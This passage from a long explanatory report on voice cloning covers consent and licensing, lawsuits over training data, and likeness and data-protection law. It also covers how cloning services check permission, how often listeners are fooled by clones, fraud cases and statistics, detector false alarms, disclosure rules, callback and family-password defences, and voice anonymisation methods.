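Impressionists have long mocked politicians without asking them, and a strict consent rule would let politicians forbid this. It could also hinder biographers, documentary-makers and reporters who want to reproduce a disputed clip. Limiting the rule to advertising and trade, as New York does, avoids much of this problem. But a synthetic voice can fool people, which an impressionist on a stage rarely does. A parody that listeners recognise as one deserves protection even if its target hates it, and the maker can usually protect it by labelling the audio clearly.

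Some actors may also object that strong protection limits their freedom. If the law lets people cancel a licence at any time, companies will pay less for one. A short licence that both sides can renew gives the buyer some certainty without committing the speaker for life.

It is also hard to honour a speaker's change of mind once a developer has trained a model on their voice. Training adjusts millions or billions of shared numbers, and no group of them holds one speaker's voice. Suppose a narrator has recorded 200 audiobooks of about ten hours each. Those 2,000 hours would be one part in 2,500 of the five million hours used to train Qwen3-TTS, the Alibaba model described earlier. Leaving them out beforehand would probably make little difference to the model's quality. Removing them afterwards would mean retraining the model or using approximate methods whose success is hard to prove, which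 is a good reason to ask for consent before training.

Without retraining, a company can still delete the sample or speaker embedding behind a clone, which removes that voice from the menu, and leave the person's recordings out of its next model. It can also refuse new samples that match the person's voice, but this would block some other people from using their own. With one false match per 1,000 comparisons, a service with a million customers who upload their own voices would reject about 1,000 of them to protect one speaker.

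### The suits over training

In May 2026, seven Illinois journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators sued Google over the recordings it used to train its speech models. The plaintiffs include Carol Marin, a Chicago broadcaster for five decades, and Lindsey Dorcus, who has narrated more than 200 audiobooks. The same group, in some cases without one member, also sued Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, ElevenLabs, Adobe and Samsung, according to *Illinois Journalists, Actors, and Vocal Artists File Class-Action Lawsuits*, an announcement by their lawyers, Loevy & Loevy.

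The main claim rests on Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before a company collects a voiceprint, it must tell the person in writing, state the purpose and duration, and obtain a written release. *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (Quasim, 2026) gives the penalties as $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. If a judge allowed the case to proceed for a hypothetical 100,000 Illinois speakers, one violation each would cost between $100 million and $500 million.

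Loevy & Loevy's *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026) cites Google's own rules as evidence that the company knew how to ask for consent. Google requires people who use its voice cloning products to record a statement that they own the voice and consent to a synthetic version of it. The plaintiffs say Google did not ask for consent from the people whose recordings trained the underlying models. They want Google to destroy their voiceprints and either destroy the models or retrain them without the data.

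In late July, Google and Meta asked the judges to dismiss the cases. Google says that it trains on licensed YouTube content (Drecksler, 2026, *Google and Meta move to dismiss voice actors' AI training suits*). It also argues that a recording being online doesn't prove Google used it, that a model can learn to speak naturally without any particular person's voiceprint, and that the plaintiffs don't claim anyone would recognise them in its products. Meta says the claim that it used the plaintiffs' recordings is speculation, and Apple's lawyers have made the same point.

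The plaintiffs' case is weak on this point because they concede that the companies never disclosed their sources of audio, though only the companies can say what they used. Oetken faced a similar problem in the Lovo case and allowed the actors to revise their training claim using public information about how such models work, but the Illinois judges may ask for more.

Testing a finished model might not show whose recordings its developer trained it on. Google's model might imitate Marin well from a short clip, but zero-shot systems do the same for people whose voices were not in their training data. A better test would compare how well the model imitates the plaintiffs with how well it imitates similar narrators whose first recordings appeared after training. Even a clear difference would be weaker evidence than the company's list of training files.

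The other dispute is about what counts as a voiceprint. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, a law firm's note to employers, explains that a plain recording is not one, but software may create one by analysing a voice in a way that links speech to a particular person. In Delgado v. Meta, a suit by an Illinois woman who had used the audio functions on Facebook and Messenger, Meta argued that it had never used her recordings to identify her. Judge Susan Illston refused to end the case. Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* (June 2026) reports that it was still in dispute whether Meta obtained the recordings in a way that could identify her.

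If the test is whether data could identify someone, Google's argument is weaker for the audio tokens used in training than for the finished model, which blends what it learned from many speakers. The narrators' complaint quotes Google's published research, in which such tokens capture speaker characteristics. The plaintiffs don't know whether Google used the same method for its products, but they allege that it did, based on their belief.

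Google makes a further defence in a separate suit, which independent musicians brought over its music model, Lyria 3. Music Business Worldwide's *Google moves to dismiss indie artists' Lyria 3 AI training lawsuit* reports that Google argues the musicians licensed this use when they uploaded their songs to YouTube. In the same motion, Google (2026) argues that the musicians haven't shown that it extracted voiceprints or that its data could identify them. The upload argument fits narrators less well, since a publisher or radio station often uploads their work. A publisher may have the right to license a recording without having the right to consent to biometric analysis on the narrator's behalf.

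In August, Quasim reported that nine suits were before seven judges in Chicago and that Apple had asked for a single judge to hear them all. In September, in the most recent voiceprint ruling of 2026, a California judge dismissed another user's case against Meta because the user had agreed to Meta's use of his personal data when he opened his account, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*. That reasoning doesn't protect a company from claims by people whose recordings somebody else posted. It also treats agreement to general terms as consent to a specific use, although few people opening a Facebook account would expect to be deciding anything about their voiceprint.

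### Likeness and data protection laws

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, treats a person's voice as property. It covers "the actual voice or a simulation" of it, and so includes the kind of imitation that left Midler's claim outside California's statute. It also applies to anyone who supplies a tool whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's voice without permission, though a general cloning service could argue that it has other main purposes. The right passes to heirs for at least ten years and continues while they keep using the voice commercially. Illinois protects a person's identity for 50 years after death and requires written consent for commercial use, according to Captain Compliance's *They Took Our Voices Without Asking*.

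The NO FAKES bill would create a similar right across the United States. Under the version introduced in 2025, a living person can license a digital replica but can't sell the right itself. The licence must be in writing, describe the intended uses and last no more than ten years. After death, the right passes to heirs for ten years, and they can renew it for up to 70 if they keep using the voice. The bill makes exceptions for news, documentaries, criticism, satire and parody.

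Denmark's government proposed a different approach in 2025, an amendment to copyright law that would let people object when others publish realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice. The protection would cover everyone, famous or not, and last until 50 years after their death, with exceptions for parody and satire.

Under European data protection law, a recording of an identifiable person is personal data, so a company needs a legal basis to use it. One is consent, which must be specific to a purpose and as easy to withdraw as to give. A developer may instead claim a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the speaker's, and use the recording without asking the speaker. Stricter rules apply when a company uses technical means to identify someone uniquely from their voice. As in Illinois, it is unclear whether these rules cover a speaker embedding that the developer uses only to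 generate speech.

Withdrawing consent affects only future use and doesn't make earlier use unlawful. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that regulators can order a company to erase a model that was trained unlawfully. EU data protection law covers only the living, though member states may add rules for the dead.

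### Licensed voices, lost voices and voices of the dead

Well-known actors can negotiate terms that Lehrman and Sage couldn't. KSL reports that Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey made deals in 2025 that allow ElevenLabs to replicate their voices. Such stars have lawyers, can refuse whole categories of use and have reputations that the company also wants to protect. A freelance narrator who refuses to license a clone may lose the job. A narrator who signs has also agreed voluntarily in the legal sense, but the signature is much weaker evidence of what they wanted.

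Cloning can preserve the voices of people who would otherwise lose them to illnesses such as motor neurone disease. In voice banking, a person records speech while they still can, and a synthetic version of their voice later reads out what they type. In 2023, Apple added a voice-banking feature to the iPhone that asks users to read a random series of phrases. Jennifer Wexton, a member of the US Congress whose illness had damaged her speech, addressed the House of Representatives in 2024 in a voice cloned from her old speeches.

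Consent is simplest when the speaker and the user are the same person, as when a patient uses a synthetic copy of their own voice. It becomes harder when a carer chooses words for a patient who can no longer type, or when software suggests whole replies, because listeners will hear those words as the patient's own. Ideally, the patient should decide in advance who may operate the voice and whether the family may keep it. A widow might treasure a recording of her husband reading a story but not want a synthetic copy of his voice to answer her questions.

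Someone who has died can't clarify their wishes about the use of their voice. For *Roadrunner* (2021), a documentary about the chef Anthony Bourdain, the director used a synthetic version of Bourdain's voice to read a few lines that he had written but never recorded. The director said he had consulted Bourdain's widow and literary executor, but the widow denied having approved it. This was a mild case because the words were Bourdain's own, but most viewers couldn't have known which lines he had spoken. Labelling the synthetic lines would have dealt with that objection, but it wouldn't have settled who was entitled to give permission. A clause in a will is therefore more useful than relatives' guesses about what the person wanted.

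### How cloning services check permission

Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested six voice cloning services in 2025 using existing audio of one of its employees. Its report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, concluded that four took no basic steps to prevent unauthorised cloning. At ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, users only had to tick a box or otherwise declare that they had the right to clone the voice, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025).

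Resemble AI and Descript required more than a ticked box. Resemble AI made users record in real time, but NBC Miami reports that the testers got past this by playing a recording from a computer. Descript required a recording of a specific consent statement, which is hard to fake without first cloning the voice on another service. Four competitors had only a tick-box, so someone could use one of them to clone the voice and pass Descript's check.

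A stronger check would show a random sentence, give the user a few seconds to read it aloud, and use speaker verification to compare that reading with the uploaded sample. This would stop someone who has only old clips and no other cloning tool. It would also turn away some honest users. In the test of verification over time described earlier, the system rejected nearly 30% of genuine recordings within a day of enrolment. Anyone who has already lost their speech, as some users of voice banking have, would fail every time, so a service needs another route for them, such as a signed form that a clinic confirms.

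Even a perfect check would show only that the speaker was present and agreed to have their voice cloned. The statement Google requires, for example, covers creating a synthetic voice model but does not specify what the model may be used to say, who may buy it or when it must be deleted. A service could ask the speaker to make those choices on the same screen, store them with the voice and apply them to each request. A narrator could then permit audiobooks, forbid political content and set an end date.

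These checks bind only the companies that run cloning as a service. People who run Qwen3-TTS on their own computers don't face any.

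## Voice cloning and impersonation

Someone who copies a voice without permission can use it to impersonate its owner, which means making a listener believe that the owner is speaking. Impersonation combines a voice that resembles the owner's with a false claim about who is speaking. A caller can make that claim outright ("Mum, it's me") or imply it by faking a phone number.

A parodist imitates a person's voice without claiming to be that person. A comedian who mimics a president on stage expects the audience to know that the comedian is talking. Someone who posts the same audio as a leaked phone call is impersonating the president.

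A licensed voice clone need not involve a false claim. An audiobook company that credits "a synthetic copy of the narrator's voice" tells its listeners the truth, and so does a patient who speaks through a clone of their own voice. But a licensed clone can still be used to impersonate someone. If a company director lets an assistant phone the bank in the director's cloned voice, the clerk is misled about who is calling, even though the director agreed. Impersonation can wrong both the person copied and the person deceived, and the person copied can't consent for the person deceived.

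An undisclosed machine voice misleads people about whether they are hearing a human. A customer may mistake a stock voice called Emma for a human clerk, but no real person is being impersonated if the voice doesn't sound like anyone in particular. Passing a machine off as human and impersonating a real person need different remedies, and researchers test them with different experiments.

### Voices as proof of identity

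For most of the telephone's history, people could reasonably treat a familiar voice as proof of who was calling, because few strangers could imitate one. Institutions also rely on voices to verify identity. Tang and Groh (2026) note in *VIPBench* that speaker verification systems help to secure bank accounts, phones and smart speakers, and provide evidence in criminal cases. Cloning undermines voice as proof of identity because it lets one person sound like another.

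Speaker verification systems are exposed to impersonation because they measure the same likeness that cloning systems try to reproduce. King writes that verification systems can be highly vulnerable to synthetic speech and need a separate check for it. Tang and Groh's results suggest that these systems are in one way easier to fool than people. Using real recordings, the researchers worked out how the similarity score from each of eleven speech models related to the share of listeners who heard two clips as one speaker, then applied that relationship to synthetic speech. For all eleven models, when the score was high, listeners answered "same" less often than the real recordings predicted. A bank that relies on the score alone could therefore accept some clones that a customer's friends would reject.

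In court cases, a forensic voice examiner normally compares a disputed recording with one from a known speaker and judges whether the evidence favours one speaker or two. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026) points out that this comparison can strongly support "same speaker" even when the disputed recording is a clone, so it doesn't protect a suspect whose voice somebody has copied.

A false recording can do harm well before an expert hears it. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) describes a high-school principal in Maryland who appeared to make racist and antisemitic remarks in an AI-generated recording. The school system put him on leave, and police guarded his home because of threats to him and his family. The people who threatened him had lost no money and had nothing to gain, but they believed the recording was real.

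### Hearing a clone as the same person

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested whether a clone passes for the person it copies. They cloned 220 American speakers with a commercial service from ElevenLabs, using two short recordings of each. Then 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and said whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers didn't tell the listeners that some of the voices were synthetic.

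The median listener answered "same" for 100% of pairs of real clips from one speaker and for 83% of pairs in which one clip was a clone. The figure was 11% for pairs of different people whom the researchers had matched for similar voices, so listeners weren't just answering "same" every time.

Tang and Groh ran a much larger test, with 1,290 listeners, 100 American public figures and clones from another company, Cartesia. These are the average shares of "same" answers:

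| Second clip, compared with a real recording of a speaker | Heard as the same person |
|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 91% |
| A different recording of the same speaker | 69% |
| A clone of the same speaker | 59% |
| A real recording of a different speaker | 26% |
| A clone of a different speaker | 27% |

Clones received fewer "same" answers in Tang and Groh's experiment (59%) than in Barrington and colleagues' (83%), but so did real second recordings. Tang and Groh took their clips from separate interviews and podcasts, where a speaker's mood and microphone vary, whereas Barrington and colleagues' volunteers recorded all their clips for one project. In both experiments, a clone received roughly 85% as many "same" answers as a real second recording.

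Individual clones varied widely around the average, with some convincing nearly every listener and others hardly any. For 26% of the clone pairs, most listeners thought they were hearing two people. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* also cites experiments with cloned voices in which a difference in accent alone biased decisions about whether two clips came from one person.

These results mostly concern strangers. In 78% of Tang and Groh's trials, listeners did not identify the speaker, even though they could choose from four names. Parents know a child's voice far better, and earlier research cited by Tang and Groh suggests that familiar listeners are less likely to mistake recordings of one speaker for two people. It is less clear whether they are also better at rejecting a clone. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes a simulated scam with seven pairs of relatives or friends, in which one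 member of each pair received a call in the other's cloned voice from the other's number. The calls were highly persuasive, but fourteen people is too few to give a success rate, and the trusted number may have contributed as much as the voice to persuading them.

### Hearing that a voice is synthetic

A clone may sound like someone's sister and still sound artificial, so researchers also ask listeners whether a clip is human or AI-generated. In Barrington and colleagues' second experiment, another 300 people judged single clips. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The popular claim that 80% of people can't detect a clone comes from confusing this experiment with the one about identity.

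*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) compared clones with voices that ElevenLabs had invented from a description of gender, age and accent. Each experiment had 50 British listeners. In the clone experiment, listeners labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices "human", a gap small enough to be chance. In the invented-voice experiment, they labelled 41% of the synthetic voices and 81% of the real ones "human". Both experiments used the same real recordings, so hearing them among more convincing fakes reduced the share labelled "human" by nearly 20 points.

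Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) played Lavan and colleagues' recordings to 172 people aged 18 to 30 and got much the same result (*Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*). The table gives the share of correct answers in each experiment.

| Experiment | Listeners | Synthetic voices | Real voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 300 | 61% | 67% |
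| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 50 | 42% | 62% |
| Ivory and colleagues, the same clones | 172 | 51% | 56% |
| Müller and Choong, 138 systems | 1,768 | 71% | 64% |

Lavan and colleagues made the task harder by using single sentences read aloud and removing breaths and background noise from all clips. Barrington and colleagues kept unscripted speech, which listeners judged more accurately.

The last row comes from *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), which reports on an online game that used 138 speech systems, some of them several years old. Players caught 75% of the fakes from one older type of system but only 61% of those from commercial services, the same as in Barrington and colleagues' experiment. Since the first version of the game in 2021, accuracy on fakes had barely changed, from 73% to 71%, but accuracy on real speech had fallen from 73% to 64%. Müller and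 Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust genuine recordings.

Lavan and colleagues' experiments suggest another explanation, that real clips seem less human to a listener who has just heard several good fakes. Some of the game's real clips also came from collections that didn't exist in 2021. The fall may therefore reflect the game more than how people listen to a voicemail. Even so, players called more than a third of the genuine clips fake. If jurors or voters are as unsure, a politician caught taking a bribe on a genuine recording can say the voice was cloned, and some people will believe it.

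Listeners are also poor judges of their own accuracy. Ivory and colleagues found that more confident participants were no more accurate about voices, though they were somewhat more accurate about faces. Participants who said they attended to breathing did slightly better, even though Lavan and colleagues had edited the breaths out. In Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues' *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people heard the openings of scam calls, half read by actors recruited online and half by synthetic voices, and identified only 37.5% correctly. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, all of which the synthetic versions also had. The experiment is weak evidence about impersonation because it used only two human and two synthetic speakers, and neither synthetic voice was a clone of anyone.

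Practice makes people slightly better at detecting synthetic speech. Players of Müller and Choong's game, who learned the answer after every round, went from 67% correct in their first five rounds to 71% after fifteen, then stopped improving. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) finds only modest gains from teaching people which cues to listen for. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic voices but did not improve their answers.

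Fake voices are probably harder to detect in real calls than in any of these tests. Participants in the experiments are already suspicious and have nothing to do except listen, while a parent who hears a sobbing child on the phone isn't thinking about audio quality.

### Family emergencies, payments and politics

In 2026, a man phoned Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in California, and said that a drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. He played a short clip of what sounded like her daughter panicking, and Del Mastro wired $5,400. When her daughter didn't appear at the agreed place, Del Mastro rang her and found she was at work. Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026) reports the case as voice cloning. That is likely but hard to confirm, because fraudsters were staging family emergencies long before they could clone voices. Fear and bad phone lines helped them, as did crying,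 which disguises a voice.

In companies, the usual target is an employee who can make payments. Barrington and colleagues mention a finance worker who paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. The call faked faces as well as voices, so no one can say how much the fake voices contributed to the deception.

The best-documented political case happened in January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary. An estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received an automated call in which President Biden's voice told them not to vote. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, had paid $150 for the 40-second recording to a magician who used ElevenLabs, whose cloning service cost as little as $5 a month. Kramer said he wanted to show the need for rules on AI. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone networks, fined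 him $6 million, and the phone company that carried the calls paid $1 million. Prosecutors also charged Kramer with about two dozen crimes, including voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

Impostors have also posed as officials to reach other officials. In May 2025, the FBI warned that somebody was impersonating senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. That summer, the State Department told its diplomats that an impostor had imitated Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. In December, the FBI renewed its warning and said such messages dated back to 2023. These targets had staff who could have checked the messages, but people are less likely to check a message that seems to come from a superior.

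### Fraud statistics and cloning

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), its yearly account of internet crime, was the first to have a section on AI. The public reported about $20.9 billion in losses in complaints submitted during 2025, of which $893 million came from 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. The $893 million covers every use of AI in fraud, including chatbots that write romantic messages, forged identity documents and fake videos of celebrities, although headlines sometimes treat it as the cost of cloned voices alone.

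| Type of fraud | Losses in complaints that mention AI, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million |
| Business email compromise (fake payment requests to companies) | over $30 million |
| Tech and customer support | $19 million |
| Confidence and romance | $19 million |
| Distress calls from a supposed relative | over $5 million |

The distress calls are the only category of loss that the FBI ties mainly to cloned voices, and they make up less than 1% of the AI total. Cloning also contributes an unknown amount to other categories. For example, a fraudster might follow a fake email from the boss with a phone call in the boss's voice, and the FBI would count the whole loss as business email compromise. iTnews reported that the FBI could confirm AI in only $632 million of the $8.6 billion in investment losses.

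The bureau says that its AI figures may be too low. Victims often don't report fraud, and someone who believed a cloned voice may never learn that it was cloned. Mistaken reports could also inflate the figures, because a victim fooled by an ordinary human impostor may prefer to blame AI. Dollar totals also leave out the suffering of, for example, a parent who spends an hour believing that their child has been kidnapped but sends no money. Older people are hit hard by AI-related fraud in general, and AARP, an American organisation for older people, attributes $352 million of the $893 million to them.

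The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) publishes larger figures that are even less informative about cloning. In 2025 it received more than a million reports of imposter scams, in which someone pretends to be from a bank or government office, or to be a relative. Southern Maryland Chronicle's *FTC reports $3.5 billion lost to imposter scams in 2025* (2026) puts losses to fake government officials at about $920 million. The FBI recorded losses of $797.9 million in its own government impersonation category. Neither agency says how many of these impostors used a synthetic voice, and most wouldn't have needed one, since few people know the voice of the official being impersonated. The two agencies' reports also overlap, so adding the figures would count some victims twice.

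Official records show only that cloned-voice distress calls cost Americans at least several million dollars in 2025, out of more than $20 billion lost to internet crime of all kinds. The true cost of these calls could be ten million dollars or several hundred million.

### A sales voice that resembles the customer

A company could exploit the similarity between a synthetic voice and the customer's own without impersonating anyone the customer knows. Research in the *Journal of Marketing Research* found that people are more easily persuaded by voices similar to their own. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor at the University of Cincinnati and a co-author, described the work to Nautilus. The researchers measured how similar the voices of entrepreneurs on the television programme *Shark Tank* were to those of the investors they pitched to. They had no recordings of backers on the crowdfunding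 site Kickstarter, so there they measured how close each entrepreneur's voice was to an average voice. They also ran experiments with AI voices.

The effect remained after the researchers controlled for gender and pitch, so it concerns timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices on the same note. Hyun thinks a similar voice may feel familiar and therefore safe. She expects the similarity to matter most when listeners have little other information, as in a short advertisement for an unknown brand. On *Shark Tank* and Kickstarter, the researchers could only observe who sounded like whom, and people who sound alike may share a region or background that also builds trust. The experiments with AI voices are better evidence that the voice itself contributes to trust.

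Hyun doesn't claim that any company does this now. But a firm whose customers talk to its app already has their voices, and it wouldn't need a full clone. The synthetic voices in the experiments were only partly like the participants' own, and Hyun suspects that an exact copy would seem creepy. When Tang and Groh tested an even mixture of two people's voices, 37% of listeners' answers identified it with the first person. A customer could hear a mixture of their own voice and a stock voice without realising why it appealed to them.

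Nobody claims that the customer is speaking, so this isn't impersonation. The objection is that it works only as long as the customer doesn't notice, and that it turns a recording made for one purpose, such as asking for the weather, into a tool for influencing the person who made it. Someone who learned that a salesman had studied tapes of their voice to imitate it would feel manipulated, and it is hard to see why software that does the same should be more acceptable. The claim in Nautilus that no regulation prevents companies from reusing voice samples in this way is too strong, given the Illinois and European rules described earlier. In much of the United States, though, a clause in an app's terms might be enough to allow it.

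### Detectors and false alarms

Software detects synthetic speech better than people do. The detector in Müller and Choong's game was right 94.5% of the time, and the players 69%. But it was trained on examples from known systems, and detectors generally do worse on systems that were not in their training data. It was also weakest, at about 84%, on speech from models that generate sound piece by piece, as a language model generates text. Qwen3-TTS and many other recent cloning systems work this way. King considers new systems a basic difficulty for detectors, along with false alarms, since every detector will label some genuine speech as fake.

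False alarms matter most when clones are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 calls to a bank use a cloned voice, and a detector is wrong 5% of the time on both cloned and genuine calls.

| | Cloned calls | Genuine calls |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as synthetic | 95 | 4,995 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 94,905 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |

The detector catches 95 of the 100 clones but also flags 4,995 genuine callers, so only about one in 54 of its 5,090 warnings is correct. Staff who check every warning will spend nearly all that time on genuine callers, and will probably start to ignore the warnings. For half the warnings to be correct, the bank would need to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1% without missing more clones.

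A detector is more useful when it runs only on calls that are already more likely to be fraudulent. If the bank runs it only on 1,000 calls that ask for a large transfer to a new account, and 100 of those are cloned, it flags 95 clones and 45 genuine customers, so about two warnings in three are correct. The bank can delay the 45 genuine transfers while it checks them, and a customer would probably rather wait an hour than lose their savings.

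If a detector on a family's phone gave a false alarm, a parent might hang up on a child who had actually been in an accident. Detectors also can't distinguish honest uses of synthetic voices from dishonest ones, so a patient who speaks through a clone of their own voice would trigger the warning on every call. Barrington and colleagues add that most detection tools work on recordings after the event, and that monitoring live calls would mean giving software access to everybody's conversations.

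### Watermarks, release limits and disclosure

Developers can also make synthetic speech easier to detect by adding an audio watermark, a signal that listeners can't hear but software can find. A service can add one to everything it generates. A watermark is good evidence that a clip is synthetic, but a clip without one may still be synthetic. Barrington and colleagues expect fraudsters to move to services that don't use watermarks. Fraudsters can also run an openly released model on their own computers and leave the watermark out.

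Developers can also limit who gets a cloning system. In 2024, OpenAI showed a system that worked from a 15-second sample but gave it only to a small group of partners, citing the risk of misuse. Such limits, and the permission checks that some services run, make misuse harder, but they delay it more than they prevent it because they don't apply to openly released models. The magician in New Hampshire used an ordinary commercial service, and a stricter one might have stopped him. Researchers can also limit what they publish. Tang and Groh published their recordings and listeners' answers but withheld guidance on making clones more convincing, because it could help fraudsters.

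Laws on disclosure mostly address automated calls and honest businesses. In February 2024, weeks after the New Hampshire calls, the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under an older American law on robocalls, so callers who use one generally need the recipient's consent in advance. The ruling covers all synthetic voices, not just clones used for impersonation. Kramer's $6 million fine was for faking the number that the calls appeared to come from, and wasn't based on this ruling.

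Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act goes further. Its main duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the website VoxRater's advice to businesses. Companies must design AI systems that talk to people so that users know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes a deepfake, including a cloned voice that would falsely seem authentic, must say that it is artificial. For clearly artistic or satirical works, the notice can be brief enough not to spoil them. Makers of speech generators must also mark their output in a form that software can read, such as a watermark. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving systems already on sale more time to comply with the marking duty, so it may not have applied to all of them in autumn 2026.

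A disclosure rule can help indirectly against fraud, even though fraudsters won't obey it. If honest companies always announce their synthetic voices, an unannounced one becomes more suspicious. The rule also gives prosecutors an offence to charge even when nobody has lost money. Disclosure settles some borderline cases too. If a museum lets visitors "talk to" a dead painter in a cloned voice and tells them the voice is cloned, it makes no false claim about who is speaking, although the painter's family may have other objections.

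### Calling back and family passwords

Listening more carefully is an unreliable defence against cloned voices. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open questions to prolong the conversation, because their listeners judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. But their synthetic clips were readings of prepared text, and a fraudster can now connect a cloned voice to a chatbot that answers questions in real time. The advice is worth following only if no better defence is available.

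The person who receives the call can usually hang up and dial the relative or colleague on a number they already have. This works however good the clone is, and it also works against a human mimic. It must be a new call to a known number, because fraudsters can make any number appear on the screen. Del Mastro's call to her daughter ended the deception in moments, and it would have saved her $5,400 if she had made it first. The fraudster will usually give a reason not to hang up, such as that the kidnappers are listening or that the police have taken the phone. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports the FBI's advice to "Take a Beat" and resist the pressure to act quickly.

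A family password helps when the real person can't answer. The participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* saw no other immediate way to fend off a fake emergency call. The password shouldn't be something a stranger could find online, such as the dog's name. Someone in real distress may forget it, so the family also needs a backup question about something only they would remember. Families should also agree that nobody will say the password unless asked, since a fraudster who hears it once can use it.

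Companies can apply the same principle by requiring a second person to approve large payments and by confirming any change of bank details through a separate channel. These rules also protect junior staff, who can tell an impatient caller claiming to be a director that they aren't allowed to make an exception. Banks can keep voice recognition as one signal among several, but a voice alone should no longer be enough to open an account.

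## How voice conversion makes a speaker anonymous

Calling back and family passwords limit the damage that a cloned voice can do, but people can also disguise their voices before they share a recording. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to do this in *Speaker Anonymization Using X-vector and Neural Waveform Models*, partly because strangers can build synthetic voices from the speech that people post online.

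Voice anonymisation alters speech to hide who is speaking while keeping the words and, where wanted, the emotion. The altered speech has the voice of a pseudo-speaker, who ideally doesn't exist. Tomashenko and colleagues give the example of a call centre that sends its recordings to another company for analysis. That company needs to know what the customers said and whether they were angry, but not who they were.

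Voice conversion changes only the voice, so a customer who gives her name and address can still be identified. It may also fail to disguise the voice. Srivastava, Tomashenko and colleagues (2020), in *Design Choices for X-vector Based Speaker Anonymization*, point out that lawyers use "anonymisation" only when the person can no longer be identified, whereas engineers use it for any attempt to achieve this, even an unsuccessful one.

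### One pseudo-speaker or many

A system can give each speaker one pseudo-speaker for all their recordings, or a new one for every utterance (usually about a sentence).

Keeping one pseudo-speaker for each person suits interviews and meetings, where listeners have to follow who is answering whom, but it also links all of a person's recordings. If a woman mentions her employer in one clip and her street in another, anyone who hears the same substitute voice in both can combine the two facts. Patino, Tomashenko and colleagues (2020), in *Speaker anonymisation using the McAdams coefficient*, suggest that "pseudonymisation" would be a better name for this, since the speaker in effect receives a false name.

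Giving every utterance a new pseudo-speaker breaks the link between clips from the same person. This suits collections of separate sentences, such as commands that a company gathers to train a speech recogniser, and the system doesn't need to know which clips come from the same person. It would make a conversation impossible to follow. Tomashenko and colleagues required one voice per speaker in their contest, the VoicePrivacy Challenge, in 2020 and 2022, then switched to treating each utterance separately in 2024. They also allowed entrants to use a single pseudo-speaker for everybody, which hides the link because all the clips sound alike.

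### Borrowing a real person's voice

King objects that some systems pick a real person from a database as the pseudo-speaker, which he considers impersonation rather than anonymisation.

Using a real person's voice as the target is not rare. In *Speaker anonymization using neural audio codec language models*, Panariello, Nespoli and colleagues (2023) took their pseudo-speakers from 130 clips of real people because they wanted to test the conversion without also having to invent voices. Two of the systems that Tomashenko and colleagues offered entrants as a starting point in 2024 convert speech into the voice of one of 247 people from the training recordings.

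Converting speech into a real person's voice can amount to impersonation, depending on what listeners believe. If they know that a system has altered the voice, nobody is claiming that the voice's owner is speaking. But a clip can be shared without its label, and then the owner's friends may think they hear him complaining about a medical condition he doesn't have. Somebody who read sentences aloud for a research collection probably didn't agree to that. Because the system protects the speaker's identity by exposing the voice owner's, a developer who uses a real voice should get the owner's permission for this purpose. An invented voice avoids most of the problem, though it will resemble some real people's voices by chance, as stock voices do.

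### Measuring what survives

Playing random noise instead of a recording would hide the speaker perfectly, so researchers also have to measure how much of the speech survives. The usual test of the words is the word error rate (WER). A speech recogniser transcribes the anonymised audio, and researchers compare its transcript with the correct one:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words in the correct transcript

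Suppose a caller says "please do not cancel my order today" and the recogniser produces "please do cancel my older today". It has deleted one word and substituted another, so the word error rate (WER) is 2/7, or 29%. WER counts both mistakes equally, although losing "not" reverses the request and "older" is easy to correct.

The WER also depends on the recogniser. Panariello and colleagues got 4.2% with one recogniser and 2.5% with another on the same unaltered audiobook readings, so figures are only safe to compare within one study. Tomashenko and colleagues also caution that the WER does not always match how well people understand the speech.

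For emotion, they use a classifier that sorts clips of actors into neutral, sad, angry and happy. The score is the unweighted average recall (UAR). Recall is the share of the clips of one emotion that the classifier gets right, and the UAR is the plain average over the four:

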